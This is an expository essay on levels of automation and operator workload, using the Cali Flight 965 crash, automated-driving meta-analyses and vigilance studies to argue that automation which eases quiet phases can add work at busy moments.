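# Levels of Automation and Operator Workload: Why Help in Quiet Phases Can Mean More Work in Emergencies

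## Levels of automation, workload and three kinds of emergency

Automation shifts some of a person's work to a machine but seldom removes the person. Pilots, anaesthetists, control-room operators and people who supervise AI systems stay responsible for a process that a machine runs most of the time, and they have to step in when plans change or something breaks. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with technical systems, have long asked how this affects the operator's workload. A recurring worry is that the machine may reduce the work when there is little to do, then add to it, or hand everything back at once, when there is a great deal.

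On 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 with two pilots, was descending towards Cali, Colombia, about three hours out of Miami. Its flight management system, a computer that stores the route and can steer the aircraft along it, makes cruising easy. At 21:36:31 the controller offered a more direct approach to a different runway, and the captain accepted. The crew now had to read another chart, locate radio beacons in the computer and lose height sooner. Less than five minutes later, at 21:41:28, the cockpit recording ended as the aircraft flew into a mountain. Four of the 163 people on board survived.

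In Aeronautica Civil's *Cali Accident Report* (1996), the Colombian investigators blamed the pilots for accepting an approach they had no time to prepare and never reconsidering it. But they also wrote that pilots only partly understand the logic of the aircraft's computer, which may help explain why using it often adds to an already high workload. *The Future Flight Deck*, a review of a 1995 paper on cockpit design, also uses a sudden change of runway as its example of such added work. Earl Wiener, whose *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989) followed 757 crews at two US airlines for three years, gave the pattern its usual name, clumsy automation.

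### How much the machine does, and which part

"Automated" can mean that a computer offers advice or that it acts alone. The best-known scale for the difference comes from remote-controlled submarines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and set out ten levels of automation. Four of them give the idea:

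- Level 2: the computer lists the possible actions, and the person chooses.
- Level 5: the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
- Level 6: the computer selects an action and carries it out unless the person stops it in time.
- Level 10: the computer selects and acts on its own, and the person may never hear of it.

Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when the operator is too busy to reply. At level 5 the automation does nothing until the operator answers, whereas at level 6 it carries out every action the operator doesn't veto in time, including bad ones. Level 6 therefore requires fewer replies, but the operator has to stop each bad action before a deadline.

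Sheridan remarked in 2000, with some concern, that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected. One problem is that the scale deals mostly with choosing and carrying out an action, whereas a machine can also help a person see and understand. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided a task into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different level. They cared about this choice because automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it.

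The table shows what a machine might do at each stage, at low and high levels of automation, when a patient's blood pressure falls after surgery.

| Stage | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The monitor shows all vital signs and highlights the falling pressure | The monitor shows only the signs that its software classes as abnormal |
| Analysing information | The software lists several diagnoses that fit | The software gives one diagnosis, internal bleeding |
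| Selecting an action | The software lists treatments, and the doctor picks one | The software picks the treatment and the dose |
| Carrying it out | An infusion pump runs at the rate that the nurse sets | The pump starts and adjusts itself |

The levels at different stages are largely independent. One hospital could fully automate diagnosis and leave every treatment decision to the doctor. In another, the doctor could make the diagnosis and enter it into software that automatically chooses the treatment. Calling both hospitals "partly automated" would hide that their doctors do different work and would have to take over different work if the software stopped.

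Researchers divide the task in different ways. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided it into monitoring displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it, and assigned each function to the person, the computer or both. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a commentary by Kaber, agreed with his more basic concern that models built on the steps of human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex real systems. The stages are a good way to describe what a machine does, but we need experiments to find out whether they also predict how an operator will cope.

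### Ranking systems by degree of automation

The routine-failure trade-off is the claim that more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. This claim only makes sense if "more" has a definition. Researchers combine level and stage into a degree of automation. One system has a higher degree of automation than another if it has a higher level at the same stage, a later stage at the same level, or both a higher level and a later stage.

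We can't use these rules to rank a high level of automation at an early stage against a low level at a late stage. Suppose software A gives a single diagnosis and does nothing about treatment, while software B leaves the diagnosis to the doctor and lists some treatments for her to consider. To rank them, we would have to know how many steps in level count as much as one step in stage.

A simple calculation shows why that can't be ignored. Suppose A has stage 2 and level 3, B has stage 3 and level 1, and each system's score is its level plus $w$ times its stage. A then scores $3 + 2w$ and B scores $1 + 3w$, so A counts as more automated if $w$ is below 2 and B does if $w$ is above 2. Nobody has measured $w$, so the order would depend on a number the researcher made up.

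Degree of automation is therefore a rank order. The gap between ranks 1 and 2 may be tiny and the gap between ranks 2 and 3 enormous, and rank 3 in an experiment on air traffic control may not match rank 3 in an experiment on a chemical plant. A study can show that performance changes as the degree rises, but because ranks have no unit, it cannot give the change per unit.

### Workload, and why an average hides the peak

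Workload is the demand that a task makes on a person relative to the time and mental capacity available. The time part is a simple ratio:

$$W = \frac{T_{\text{required}}}{T_{\text{available}}}$$

If the steps for a new approach take six minutes and the crew has four, $W$ is 1.5, and the crew has to skip a step, rush it or find more time. Automation mostly changes the numerator, the time needed, by doing steps for the crew or by adding steps such as typing and checking. The crew can often increase the denominator, the time available. Flight 965's pilots could have done this by breaking off the approach. According to Aeronautica Civil, their only remark about time after accepting the new runway was when the captain asked whether they had time to pull the chart out.

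Workload depends on more than how long tasks take. Two tasks can fit into the available time and still interfere with each other, because both need the eyes or because one interrupts while the pilot is holding figures in memory for the other. Automation tends to shift work toward mental tasks that are harder to observe. Wiener, in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, reported that automated cockpits reduce visible physical work but demand a lot of planning, choosing between alternatives and monitoring.

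Demand can also be so low that attention or readiness suffers, which is called underload. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which operators have very high responsibility but very little to do. Such jobs would get an excellent score on the ratio above despite the risk of underload.

Researchers measure workload in three main ways, and the results can disagree. The most common is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their own effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. The ratings pick up strain that an observer would not notice. They also depend on memory, and an operator who missed much of what happened may sincerely report that the session was easy.

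Another approach is to give people a secondary task, such as pressing a button at each tone, and to tell them that the main task comes first. If they start missing tones, the main task has used up their spare capacity. This can show the minute they ran out, which a questionnaire at the end cannot. But the secondary task adds to the workload, and it only detects competition for the capacities it uses, so a listening task may not suffer much when the main task overloads the eyes. Some people also keep up with the secondary task and let their performance on the main one decline.

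Physiological measures, such as heart rate, pupil size and electrical activity of the brain, run continuously and require no action from the operator. However, they also respond to things other than workload. Pupils widen in dim light and the heart speeds up from fear, so a change in the signal does not by itself show that workload has changed.

Whichever measure researchers choose, they have to decide how much time to cover with one number. Take a flight of 192 minutes, which was Flight 965's estimated time en route, and suppose that automation makes the first 187 minutes easier and the last five harder. The ratios here are invented:

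| | First 187 minutes | Last 5 minutes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without automation | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| With automation | 0.20 | 1.50 | 0.23 |

Automation has cut average workload by almost half, but the automated flight is the only one in which the crew ever has more to do than time allows. A study that reports one rating per session could find a real, large benefit but miss the five minutes that matter most for safety. Researchers have to measure busy moments separately to test whether automation adds work to them.

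### Situation awareness

An operator can have time to spare and still lack situation awareness, which is knowledge of what is going on. Aeronautica Civil, following the engineer Mica Endsley, defines it as perceiving the relevant elements around you, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next.

Flight 965's crew lost all three. Shortly before the runway offer, the captain had told the computer to fly directly to Cali. This deleted every intermediate point from the display, including the Tulua beacon, where the new approach began. The pilots did not see that Tulua was gone, and when they searched for it, they did not understand that it was already behind them. Nothing on the recording suggests that they foresaw the mountains until the ground proximity warning sounded.

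In a simulator, the usual direct test of situation awareness is to freeze the scene without warning, blank the displays and ask questions. A controller might have to give an aircraft's current altitude, explain why it is turning and predict which two aircraft will come close in the next few minutes. The experimenter checks the answers against the simulator's data. Endsley's version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. It interrupts the task, so it cannot be used in a real cockpit, and people score better if they remember things they would normally look up. Questionnaires in which operators rate their own awareness are easier to use, but operators cannot report information they do not realize they missed.

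Researchers also infer poor awareness from errors. If an operator overlooks a fault because no alarm sounded, or follows wrong advice that the displays contradict, researchers conclude that the operator did not understand the situation. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because the operator might have understood the situation but been too slow.

Situation awareness, workload and performance need to be measured separately because one can change without a similar change in the others. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, thirty people ran a simulated control task at various levels of automation. When the computer selected the option, people had a lower workload and higher situation awareness, but the joint performance of person and machine improved only slightly.

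### Three kinds of emergency

At least three kinds of situation are called emergencies, and the operator faces a different problem in each. People often say that automation "makes emergencies harder" without saying which kind they mean.

In a busy phase, the automation works and needs attention, as it did in the Cali accident. The approach chart labelled the Rozo beacon "R", so one of the pilots typed R into the computer. The computer listed twelve beacons with that identifier, nearest first, and the pilot selected the top one, which was Romeo, near Bogotá, about 132 miles away. Rozo was not on the list because the database held it only under its full name. The computer worked as designed and turned the aircraft towards the selected beacon, away from the airport. FAA's *Boeing 757-223*, the US aviation regulator's summary of the accident, adds that the ground proximity warning system also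 functioned normally.

In an automation failure, the automation stops, errs or reaches its limits, and the operator has to notice and then take over. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) gives examples. In one, a device that should have levelled the aircraft at a chosen altitude malfunctioned, and the pilots did not notice until they were well below it. Another failure, on a Nord 262 twin-engine propeller aircraft, was fatal. The aircraft had a device that detects a loss of engine power after take-off and turns that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the wind, so that the crew will not shut down the wrong engine in the confusion. A hose in the sensing mechanism broke, and the device turned the blades of the right-hand engine, which was running properly. The crew then shut down the left-hand engine, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific.

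The remaining kind of emergency is a process fault, in which something goes wrong in the aircraft, plant or patient while the automation keeps working. The automation can help by giving the operator time, as when an autopilot holds height and heading while the crew deals with a failed engine. But it can also hide the problem. If the patient from the earlier example is bleeding, a self-adjusting pump may keep raising the dose of the drug that supports blood pressure. The blood pressure reading then stays steady while the patient gets worse, and the doctor learns of the problem only when the pump can no longer compensate.

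Some accidents begin as one kind of emergency and turn into another. In December 1972 an Eastern Airlines L-1011 was approaching Miami when a landing-gear light failed to come on. The crew left the aircraft on autopilot at 2,000 feet and tried to fix the lamp. As Wiener and Curry recount, nobody noticed that the autopilot had disengaged and that the aircraft was in a slow descending spiral, even though an altitude alert sounded. The crew were too occupied with a suspected process fault to notice the loss of the automation. At Kathmandu in 1992, a Thai Airways A310 crew dealt with a system anomaly during a busy approach and then lost track of their course. Aeronautica Civil noted that this crew, like the one at Cali, kept working at the flight computer to find out where they were and flew into high ground.

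The evidence differs for each kind of emergency. Evidence on busy phases comes largely from accident investigations and pilots' own accounts, which describe the problem in detail but rarely compare it with the same few minutes flown without the computer. Automation failure has been studied in controlled experiments, where researchers let people work with a reliable system, then switch it off and see how well they manage by hand. The comparison is clean, but most participants have been students doing simplified tasks. Process faults are harder to stage because they require a simulator that can reproduce realistic faults while its automation keeps running, and operators who know the plant well enough to diagnose them. Experiments on automation failure therefore don't measure how much work a runway change adds, or whether a working autopilot helps or hinders a crew with a failed engine.

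## How automation lowers workload in routine operation

Most of a flight, a hospital shift or a motorway drive is routine, and automation can spare the operator a good deal of work then. It can take over manual tasks, such as moving the flight controls or adjusting the rate of a drip, and calculations, such as working out where an aircraft should begin its descent. At higher levels of automation, the machine also makes choices, and the operator only has to accept them.

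Automation also gives operators new work. They have to watch both the process and the machine, check that the machine is doing what they meant it to do, and keep track of its mode, the way it is working at that moment. A driver using cruise control, for example, has to remember whether it is holding a speed, holding a distance from the car ahead, or doing nothing because the driver touched the brake a minute ago.

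If $R$ is the work that automation removes and $A$ is the work that it adds, then

$$W_{\text{automated}} = W_{\text{manual}} - R + A$$

Workload falls when $R$ is larger than $A$, rises when $A$ is larger, and stays the same when they are equal. An unchanged workload can mean that the automation changed little or that it replaced one demanding job with another, and we can't tell which from a total score. The simplest version of the NASA-TLX, for example, is the plain average of six ratings. If a driver's physical demand falls by 30 points while mental demand and frustration each rise by 15, the average stays the same.

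People can also neglect the added work more easily than the work it replaced. De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014) point out in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* that a driver who steers by hand has to look at the road and correct the steering at least every three seconds. A driver who stops doing that soon leaves the lane, whereas one who stops monitoring a car that steers itself usually comes to no harm. In one experiment they describe, 7 of 39 drivers left the automation on while it drove them above the speed limit. A fall in workload may therefore mean either that the job has become easier or that the operator has stopped doing the new part of it.

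### Workload in automated cars

Driving has the most data on this exchange. The systems differ in what they do and in what they require of the driver:

- Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a set speed and slows down to keep a distance from the car ahead. The driver steers.
- Partial automation controls both speed and steering, but the driver must watch the road all the time. It is level 2 on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, which runs from 0 to 5 and is separate from Sheridan and Verplank's.
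- High automation also controls both, and the driver may look away until the car gives a warning.

De Winter and colleagues pooled 37 studies with 1,049 participants. In 32 of the studies, drivers rated their workload on a questionnaire. In 12, they did a secondary task at their own pace, such as comparing figures on a display in the car. Some studies used both methods.

| | Manual | ACC | Highly automated |
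|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload, 0 to 100 | 43.5 | 38.6 | 22.7 |
| Display tasks completed, manual = 100 | 100 | 112 | 261 |

Drivers rated ACC as less work than manual driving in 22 of 24 comparisons, and high automation as less work in all 15. The reduction with ACC is small, probably because the driver still has to steer and so must keep watching the road. In a simulator experiment by Young and Stanton (2007) with 114 participants, people completed 143 visual tasks when the car steered but only 85 when it controlled the speed.

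The size of the fall in workload is less certain than its direction. Six of the 15 comparisons between manual and highly automated driving come from experiments by Young and Stanton, where the mean rating fell from 61 to 15. In the other nine, it fell from 38 to 28, based on the scores that de Winter and colleagues list. Young and Stanton's drivers also had to compare figures on a display while driving, so their ratings probably covered both tasks. This may explain why they rated manual driving as so hard and automated driving as so easy.

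None of these columns covers partial automation as carmakers now sell it. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 1,482 participants, found no overall difference in workload between partially automated and manual driving. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads. The standardized mean change, which is the difference between two conditions divided by how much people's scores vary, was 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.15), where positive numbers mean that manual driving was more work. Both ends of that interval are closer to zero than 0.2, the conventional threshold for a small effect.

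Individual studies disagreed about whether automation lowers workload. Banks and Stanton (2016) tested 32 drivers on real roads, who reported more workload with automation, including more mental demand, effort and frustration. Naujoks and colleagues (2016) also tested 32 drivers on real roads, but these drivers reported less effort with automation. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2022) found no difference in overall workload among 26 people in a simulator, although those who drove manually rated physical demand higher.

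### Why the two reviews disagree

The most obvious explanation is that drivers must constantly supervise a partially automated car. Both partial and high automation remove the same steering and braking, so $R$ is about equal, but the added supervision makes $A$ larger for partial automation. I would give this explanation more weight if the reviews had defined partial and high automation the same way. De Winter and colleagues counted any system that controlled both speed and steering as highly automated, so they classified Saxby and colleagues' 2013 simulator experiments as high automation. Vasta and Biondi classified the same experiments as partial automation.

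The reviews also measured workload differently. The ratings in the table above all come from questionnaires, whereas Vasta and Biondi combined questionnaires with physiological signals and reaction times. Analysed separately, the questionnaires suggested less work with automation (0.23, not statistically significant), physiological signals showed no difference, and reaction times suggested slightly more work (−0.13). The overall "no difference" is therefore partly an average of measures that disagree. Measures can disagree even within one group of drivers. Stapel and colleagues (2019) tested 16 people on the road. The drivers responded more slowly to a signal when the automation was on, yet those with experience of such cars rated automated driving as less work.

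How much automation lowers workload seems to depend a good deal on what else the driver has to do. Vasta and Biondi found that people rated manual driving as clearly more work than automated driving in studies where they did a side task in both conditions (0.58), but the difference almost vanished without a side task (0.06). This fits the large fall in workload in Young and Stanton's experiments. Automation gives the most relief to people who have another task that needs their eyes and attention, and may give very little to those who only supervise.

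Simulator use seems like a weaker explanation. Almost all the studies in the 2014 review used simulators, which is a good reason to doubt its exact numbers, but Vasta and Biondi found no significant difference in workload between 13 road samples and 13 simulator samples. Missing studies are also unlikely to explain their null result. They found signs of publication bias, but journals tend to leave out studies that find no difference, and adding those would bring the average closer to zero.

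### Watching is work

Supervising a car can be as much work as driving it. In 2008, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued that vigilance tasks, in which a person watches for rare events over a long period, are also demanding and stressful. Their paper, *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, reviewed studies of workload, stress and brain activity. Psychologists had long thought such tasks were dull but easy, and that people missed more events as time passed because too little was happening to keep them alert.

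In one of the experiments behind this view, reported in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) had 64 students act as quality inspectors for 50 minutes. Every three seconds, the students saw a picture of a "part" for a fifth of a second. It showed a large dot with a smaller one on each side. In 5% of the pictures, one of the small dots was half a centimetre too far out, which meant the part was faulty. Half the students pressed a key for each faulty part. The other half pressed it for each good part and did nothing for the faulty ones, a version that other researchers had designed to make people respond mindlessly.

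Both groups detected fewer faults as time went on. Their NASA-TLX workload scores were almost the same in both versions and near the upper end of the scale, well above the scores of other students who sorted playing cards by suit. Mind-wandering alone would not explain these scores, because it should have led to low reported workload, particularly in the "mindless" version. The inspectors also reported more worry and distress than the card sorters, and less engagement.

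The comparison with card sorting is not quite fair, since the sorters worked for four minutes and the inspectors for fifty. An inspector who glances away for a second can also miss a part, whereas most hazards on a road stay in view for longer. But other evidence supports the finding. *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index*, a study of patient monitoring, cites a 2015 analysis of published NASA-TLX scores in which 174 monitoring tasks averaged 52, compared with 42 for driving a car.

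Researchers still disagree about why performance declines. Pattyn, Neyt and colleagues (2008) describe the two usual explanations, which are that operators withdraw their attention because they have too little to do, or that they become less able to keep up the effort. Helton and Russell (2015) mention attempts to combine them. The choice matters less for an operator's workload than it seems, because someone can be bored and working hard at the same time. Air traffic controllers, for example, sit still and watch screens, and *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a systematic review, describes their work as physically light but constantly demanding attention.

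The effort of monitoring also depends on the display. In the patient-monitoring study, people rated their workload at a mean of 55 with conventional monitors and 40 with displays designed to make the patient's condition easier to grasp. Designers can therefore lower $A$ without adding automation.

### A low rating does not mean that the operator is at rest

A workload score in the twenties doesn't show that someone has nothing to do. Highly automated driving got a mean rating of 23, but active work can score about as low. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* reports a mean NASA-TLX score of 25 across 19 articles for the easy version of a standard laboratory test in which people handle several cockpit-like tasks at once, and 63 for the hard version. People doing the easy version were still tracking, monitoring and responding. The comparison between such different studies is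 rough, because people judge "low" and "high" against whatever they are used to.

A low effort rating doesn't show that operators are ready to act. De Waard and colleagues (1999) had 20 people ride in a simulated automated car that followed the vehicle ahead at a gap of a quarter of a second or less. That gap leaves a human no time to react, yet the participants rated their effort at 11 out of 100. De Winter and colleagues suggest that the rating was low because participants had no other task and nothing to do. It reflected the effort they were making, which can be far below what the situation would demand if the automation stopped.

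Low effort can also lead to drowsiness. Cha (2003) asked 25 people to press a switch when a red lamp came on. They took 1.06 seconds on average when driving manually and 1.73 seconds in the automated car. Many complained of feeling drowsy, although each automated session lasted only about ten minutes. A slow response alone would not have shown whether these people were drowsy or overloaded. Vasta and Biondi warn of the same ambiguity in the reaction times they reviewed and recommend checking them against ratings or physiological signals.

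### What people do with the freed capacity

Drivers usually use the spare capacity for something else. In a simulator study by Carsten and colleagues (2012), 49 people watched DVDs for 33% of the time in a highly automated car and 3% of the time when driving manually. Llaneras and colleagues (2013) had 12 people drive an automated car on a test track for up to two hours. Ten reached for something in the rear of the car, eight ate, and six texted or sent e-mails. Omae and colleagues (2005) warned 30 drivers that they would have to take over if the steering failed. Eight still fell asleep, and drivers said that the task was boring and they had nothing to do.

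These were early demonstrations on tracks and in simulators, where people may feel safer than in traffic. With partial automation, which the driver is supposed to supervise, the effects are smaller but in the same direction. Vasta and Biondi found that drivers looked away from the road more when the automation was on, a medium-sized effect (0.51) with no sign of publication bias. Drivers also took up more side tasks (0.28), but this came mostly from three simulator samples, and the road studies alone showed no significant increase. I wouldn't read much into that null result, because in most of the road studies a researcher was watching or the rules restricted phone use, and most people text less when an experimenter is present.

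Drivers may do more side tasks once they are used to partial automation. In two of the studies that Vasta and Biondi reviewed, only drivers who already knew partial automation did more side tasks when it was on. They suggest that people try to keep demand at a comfortable level. A driver turns the radio down before a difficult junction and picks up a phone at a red light, and may also pick up a phone when the car needs little from them. This is a hypothesis about motives, but it would explain how workload can stay the same while drivers look at the road less.

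Drivers can also use spare capacity for the driving itself. Davis and colleagues (2008) asked 12 people in a military convoy to spot objects along the route. They found 47% of the objects when the vehicle drove itself and 39% when they drove. In a study by Barnard and Lai (2010), six people had to do visual side tasks while driving. They noticed 63% of the sheep and police cars that appeared by the road when the automation was on and 77% when it was off. Automation left both groups with more spare attention, but only the convoy drivers were told to use it on what was outside the vehicle.

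Suppose that driving takes 40% of a person's capacity without automation and 20% with it, and that watching a film takes another 50% (the numbers are invented). A driver without automation then has 60% in reserve. A driver with automation has 80%, but only 30% while watching a film, which is half the manual driver's reserve. It would be even less if capacity shrank when demand stayed low. The driver can get the 50% back by turning away from the film, but will have to use some of it to find out what has been happening on the road.

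## How automation adds work at the busiest moments

Automation can add work even when every part works as designed. The balance between the work it removes, $R$, and the work it adds, $A$, changes from minute to minute. Clumsy automation reduces workload in quiet phases but increases it in busy ones.

### Looking down near the airport

Wiener asked Boeing 757 crews about their training, their errors, how they managed workload and their views on automation, and they compared the aircraft with older models they had flown. According to *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, the crews were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on their workload and their ability to manage the flight.

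Wiener's later summary of the findings is just as divided on overall workload, which automation "may" increase or decrease. It is more definite that crews spent less time looking up and out of the cockpit in the terminal area, the airspace around an airport. Pilots program the flight computer using a keyboard and screen below the windows, and near an airport they must also watch for other aircraft.

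Wiener also found that air traffic control limited crews' use of the 757's features, especially vertical navigation, which plans and flies the climb and descent. If a controller asks for a different altitude or speed, the crew have to change the descent plan the computer made during cruise or fly without it.

Changing the plan takes several steps. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes how pilots have to find the right page on the display, recall the format in which the computer accepts an entry, and type it in. The computer offers at least five ways of changing altitude, which differ in how much the automation does. The pilot has to choose one, know how to switch to it smoothly, and remember afterwards which one is active. Pilots have plenty of time for this during cruise. But in studies by Nadine Sarter and David Woods, pilots easily lost track of the automation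 when events moved quickly, and missed mode changes that happened without their input.

Each pilot can also lose track of what the other is doing. In an older cockpit, one pilot can often tell by seeing which lever or dial the other reaches for. Typing looks much the same whatever the instruction, so the pilots have to tell each other more when they are already talking to the controller.

We can't tell from these accounts whether the same pilots would have had less work in an older aircraft. Wiener and colleagues came closer to an answer in *The impact of cockpit automation on crew coordination and communication* (1991). They compared airline crews in simulators of two aircraft from the same family, the DC-9-30, which has a traditional cockpit, and the MD-88, a later derivative with computer screens and more automation. The DC-9 crews rated their workload lower. They also did better wherever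 performance differed, though the differences were generally small. The severity of the crews' errors did not differ significantly.

This is good evidence against assuming that a more automated cockpit must mean less work. It is weaker evidence for clumsy automation, because a crew's rating of a whole mission doesn't show which minutes were harder. The two cockpits also differ in many ways, and different crews flew them, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the automation.

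### Why trouble brings more work with the machine

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) explains this pattern with the "escalation principle". The more trouble there is in the aircraft, plant or patient, or the faster events move, the more information people have to process to cope. They monitor more things, decide more often what to look at next, and talk to each other more. If using the automation also takes work, that work tends to come at the same time.

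A late change of runway shows how this happens:

1. The controller offers a different runway, and the crew have to decide whether they can lose enough height in time.
2. They find the new chart, read it and agree on how to fly the approach. They would have to do this in any aircraft.
3. The route stored in the computer now leads to the wrong runway, so one pilot has to enter the new one.
4. The crew check the route that the computer has produced, including any points left over from the old one.
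5. They check which mode is active, and whether the aircraft is starting to do what they intended.

Steps 3 to 5 exist only because of the automation, but the controller's offer triggers them along with the first two. All five require the crew's visual attention in the same few minutes. Without a runway change, the crew would have done the computer work much earlier, probably at the gate or in cruise.

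The first part of the escalation principle is hard to dispute, since trouble almost by definition means there is more to find out and decide. The second part applies only if the machine needs more attention when there is trouble, and some machines may need little. Woods and his colleagues based the principle on observations, incidents and pilots' reports, and it doesn't predict how much the work will grow.

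In a hypothetical example, a flight has an hour of cruise and a five-minute approach, and the controller changes the runway at the start of the approach.

| | Work without automation | Work with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Approach, 5 minutes | 3.5 minutes of flying | 1.5 minutes of flying, 3 of reprogramming and checking |
| Total | 23.5 minutes | 14.5 minutes |
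| Workload ratio in the approach | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Automation saves nine minutes of work on this flight but raises the peak workload. During the approach, $R$ is 2 minutes, because the crew do less flying, and $A$ is 3 minutes, because they have to reprogram and check the computer. The peak rises whenever $A$ is larger than $R$ in the busiest period, however much work the automation saved earlier. If the reprogramming and checking took less than two minutes, the automated approach would be less work than the manual one.

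The table leaves out the new chart and the discussion of the approach, which both crews need. If these take another minute, the ratios become 0.90 and 1.10, and only the crew with the automation runs out of time. Whether the extra computer work is a nuisance or a danger can therefore depend on how much other work the crew has.

### When it is quicker to do without

The crew in the example could switch off the flight computer's guidance and fly the approach by hand. Pilots do this. Woods and colleagues report that when the pace increased, for example in crowded airspace with frequent new instructions, pilots tended to abandon the complex modes for simpler, more direct ones. They called it "escaping" from the computer. One airline training manager's comment to Woods and Sarter was that the most important thing to learn is when to click the automation off.

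These pilots may be right to leave a helpful tool unused when they seem to need it most. Kirlik (1991), in *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, showed that not using an aid can be the best choice. He analysed an experiment in which people flew a simulated scout helicopter over a partly forested area for 30 minutes at a time, looking for cargo and enemy craft. They also commanded four other helicopters by typing instructions. Five of the crews had only one person, who had to do both jobs.

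The operator could engage the scout's autopilot by marking a destination on a map and pressing a button, and the autopilot then steered around the trees. It flew at no more than 75% of the top manual speed and used more fuel. The experimenters therefore expected the lone operators to fly by hand most of the time, engage the autopilot whenever they had to type, and then take over again.

Two of the five pilots used the autopilot almost all the time and one almost never did. The other two flew both with and without it, but were no more likely to have it on while typing than at other times.

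This was probably because engaging the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds and most typing sessions lasted only 5 to 15 seconds, so an operator could spend longer setting up the autopilot than using it. Some typing was also urgent, and delaying it could mean losing one of the other helicopters.

Kirlik used a Markov decision process to work out when engaging the autopilot would be worthwhile. In this type of model, a system moves between states, the operator chooses an action in each, and each state earns points at a certain rate. The states were manual or automatic flight, with or without a need to type. Flying on autopilot earned 1 point per second. Flying by hand earned $M$ points per second, but nothing while the operator was typing. Typing sessions lasted 10 seconds on average, with 40 seconds between them, and disengaging the autopilot took 1 second.

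We can approximate his result by looking at one average cycle of flying and typing. Let $E$ be the number of seconds it takes to engage the autopilot, and $P$ the points lost for each second that the typing has to wait. Engaging the autopilot for every typing session then beats flying by hand throughout if

$$\frac{40M + 10 - PE}{51 + E} > \frac{40M}{50}$$

On the left, the operator earns $40M$ points by hand and 10 from the autopilot during the typing, but loses $PE$ points because the typing starts late. Engaging the autopilot also adds $E$ seconds to the cycle, and disengaging it adds 1 second. On the right, the operator earns $40M$ points, and the helicopter sits still during the typing.

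An operator who flies 40% better than the autopilot has an $M$ of 1.4. If the typing can wait without penalty and the autopilot takes one second to engage, this operator earns about 1.27 points per second by using it for each session, compared with 1.12 by hand. The advantage disappears when the autopilot takes just under 8 seconds to engage, which is about what it took in the experiment. If each second of delay loses 5 points, the advantage disappears at about 1.5 seconds. Kirlik's full model gives similar limits. It also explains why some operators rarely switched, because someone who flies no better than the autopilot should leave it on all the time, and a good pilot with urgent typing should leave it off.

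This model describes what a well-adapted operator would do, and Kirlik did not claim that people make such calculations. He also couldn't measure the penalty for delay precisely. The helicopter was unusually easy to leave unattended, since it coasted to a stop at a constant height when nobody was flying it. A neglected airliner keeps moving, so its pilots have a stronger reason to engage an autopilot before turning to something else. Still, Kirlik notes that Berg and Sheridan (1985) found a similar reluctance to use the autopilot in an aircraft simulation, where it was not worth the time and effort of engaging it.

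The same reasoning applies to reprogramming a flight computer. Three minutes of typing is worthwhile if the computer will then fly for an hour, but with five minutes left, there is little time for it to save the pilot as much work as the typing took.

### Moving the work to a quieter time

An anaesthetist can't solve the problem by switching off the patient monitor. In *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, Cook and Woods (1996) observed a hospital's introduction of a new computerized monitoring system for heart surgery. The old equipment was a set of separate devices, each displaying data from one kind of sensor. The new system combined the data on one screen, with windows that the doctors could open and arrange, and a large set of menus.

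The system mainly automated the collection and display of information, and left treatment to the doctors. Woods and colleagues describe how the doctors now had to operate the display as well as read it. They had to remember where things were in the menus and call up closely related data one after another, even though they needed to see them together. They also had to clear away windows from time to time, because an open window could cover a reading that was about to change.

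None of this is hard when the patient is stable. When the patient's condition changes quickly, the doctors need more data and have to check it more often, so they also have to do more with the windows and menus. This extra work therefore tended to come when they most needed to watch the patient.

The doctors worked around this by changing both the system and their own work. They settled on one fixed screen arrangement, in which each reading always had the same place, and ignored most of the other options. They tried to do whatever the system required during quiet periods, so that they wouldn't have to touch it in busy ones, and developed set routines to avoid getting lost in the menus. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance*, an earlier report on the introduction of this kind of system, had already described how users tailor both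 the technology and their tasks.

This is a sensible response to the escalation principle, because the doctors couldn't eliminate the work but could do some of it earlier. In doing so, they gave up much of the flexibility that was supposed to be an advantage of the new system. Woods and colleagues add that such adaptations can be brittle, meaning they work in a narrow range of situations and cause problems in others. For example, a fixed screen suits the operation the doctors expected, but if something else happens, the reading they need may be several menus away.

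Sometimes there is no good way to move the work to a quieter time. Woods and colleagues also describe an automatic infusion controller that delivers drugs to control blood pressure and heart rate during heart surgery. The doctor sets a rate in drops per minute, and the device counts the drops and adjusts the flow. It has three buttons, each with several functions, and a small display. Doctors may set up as many as six for one operation.

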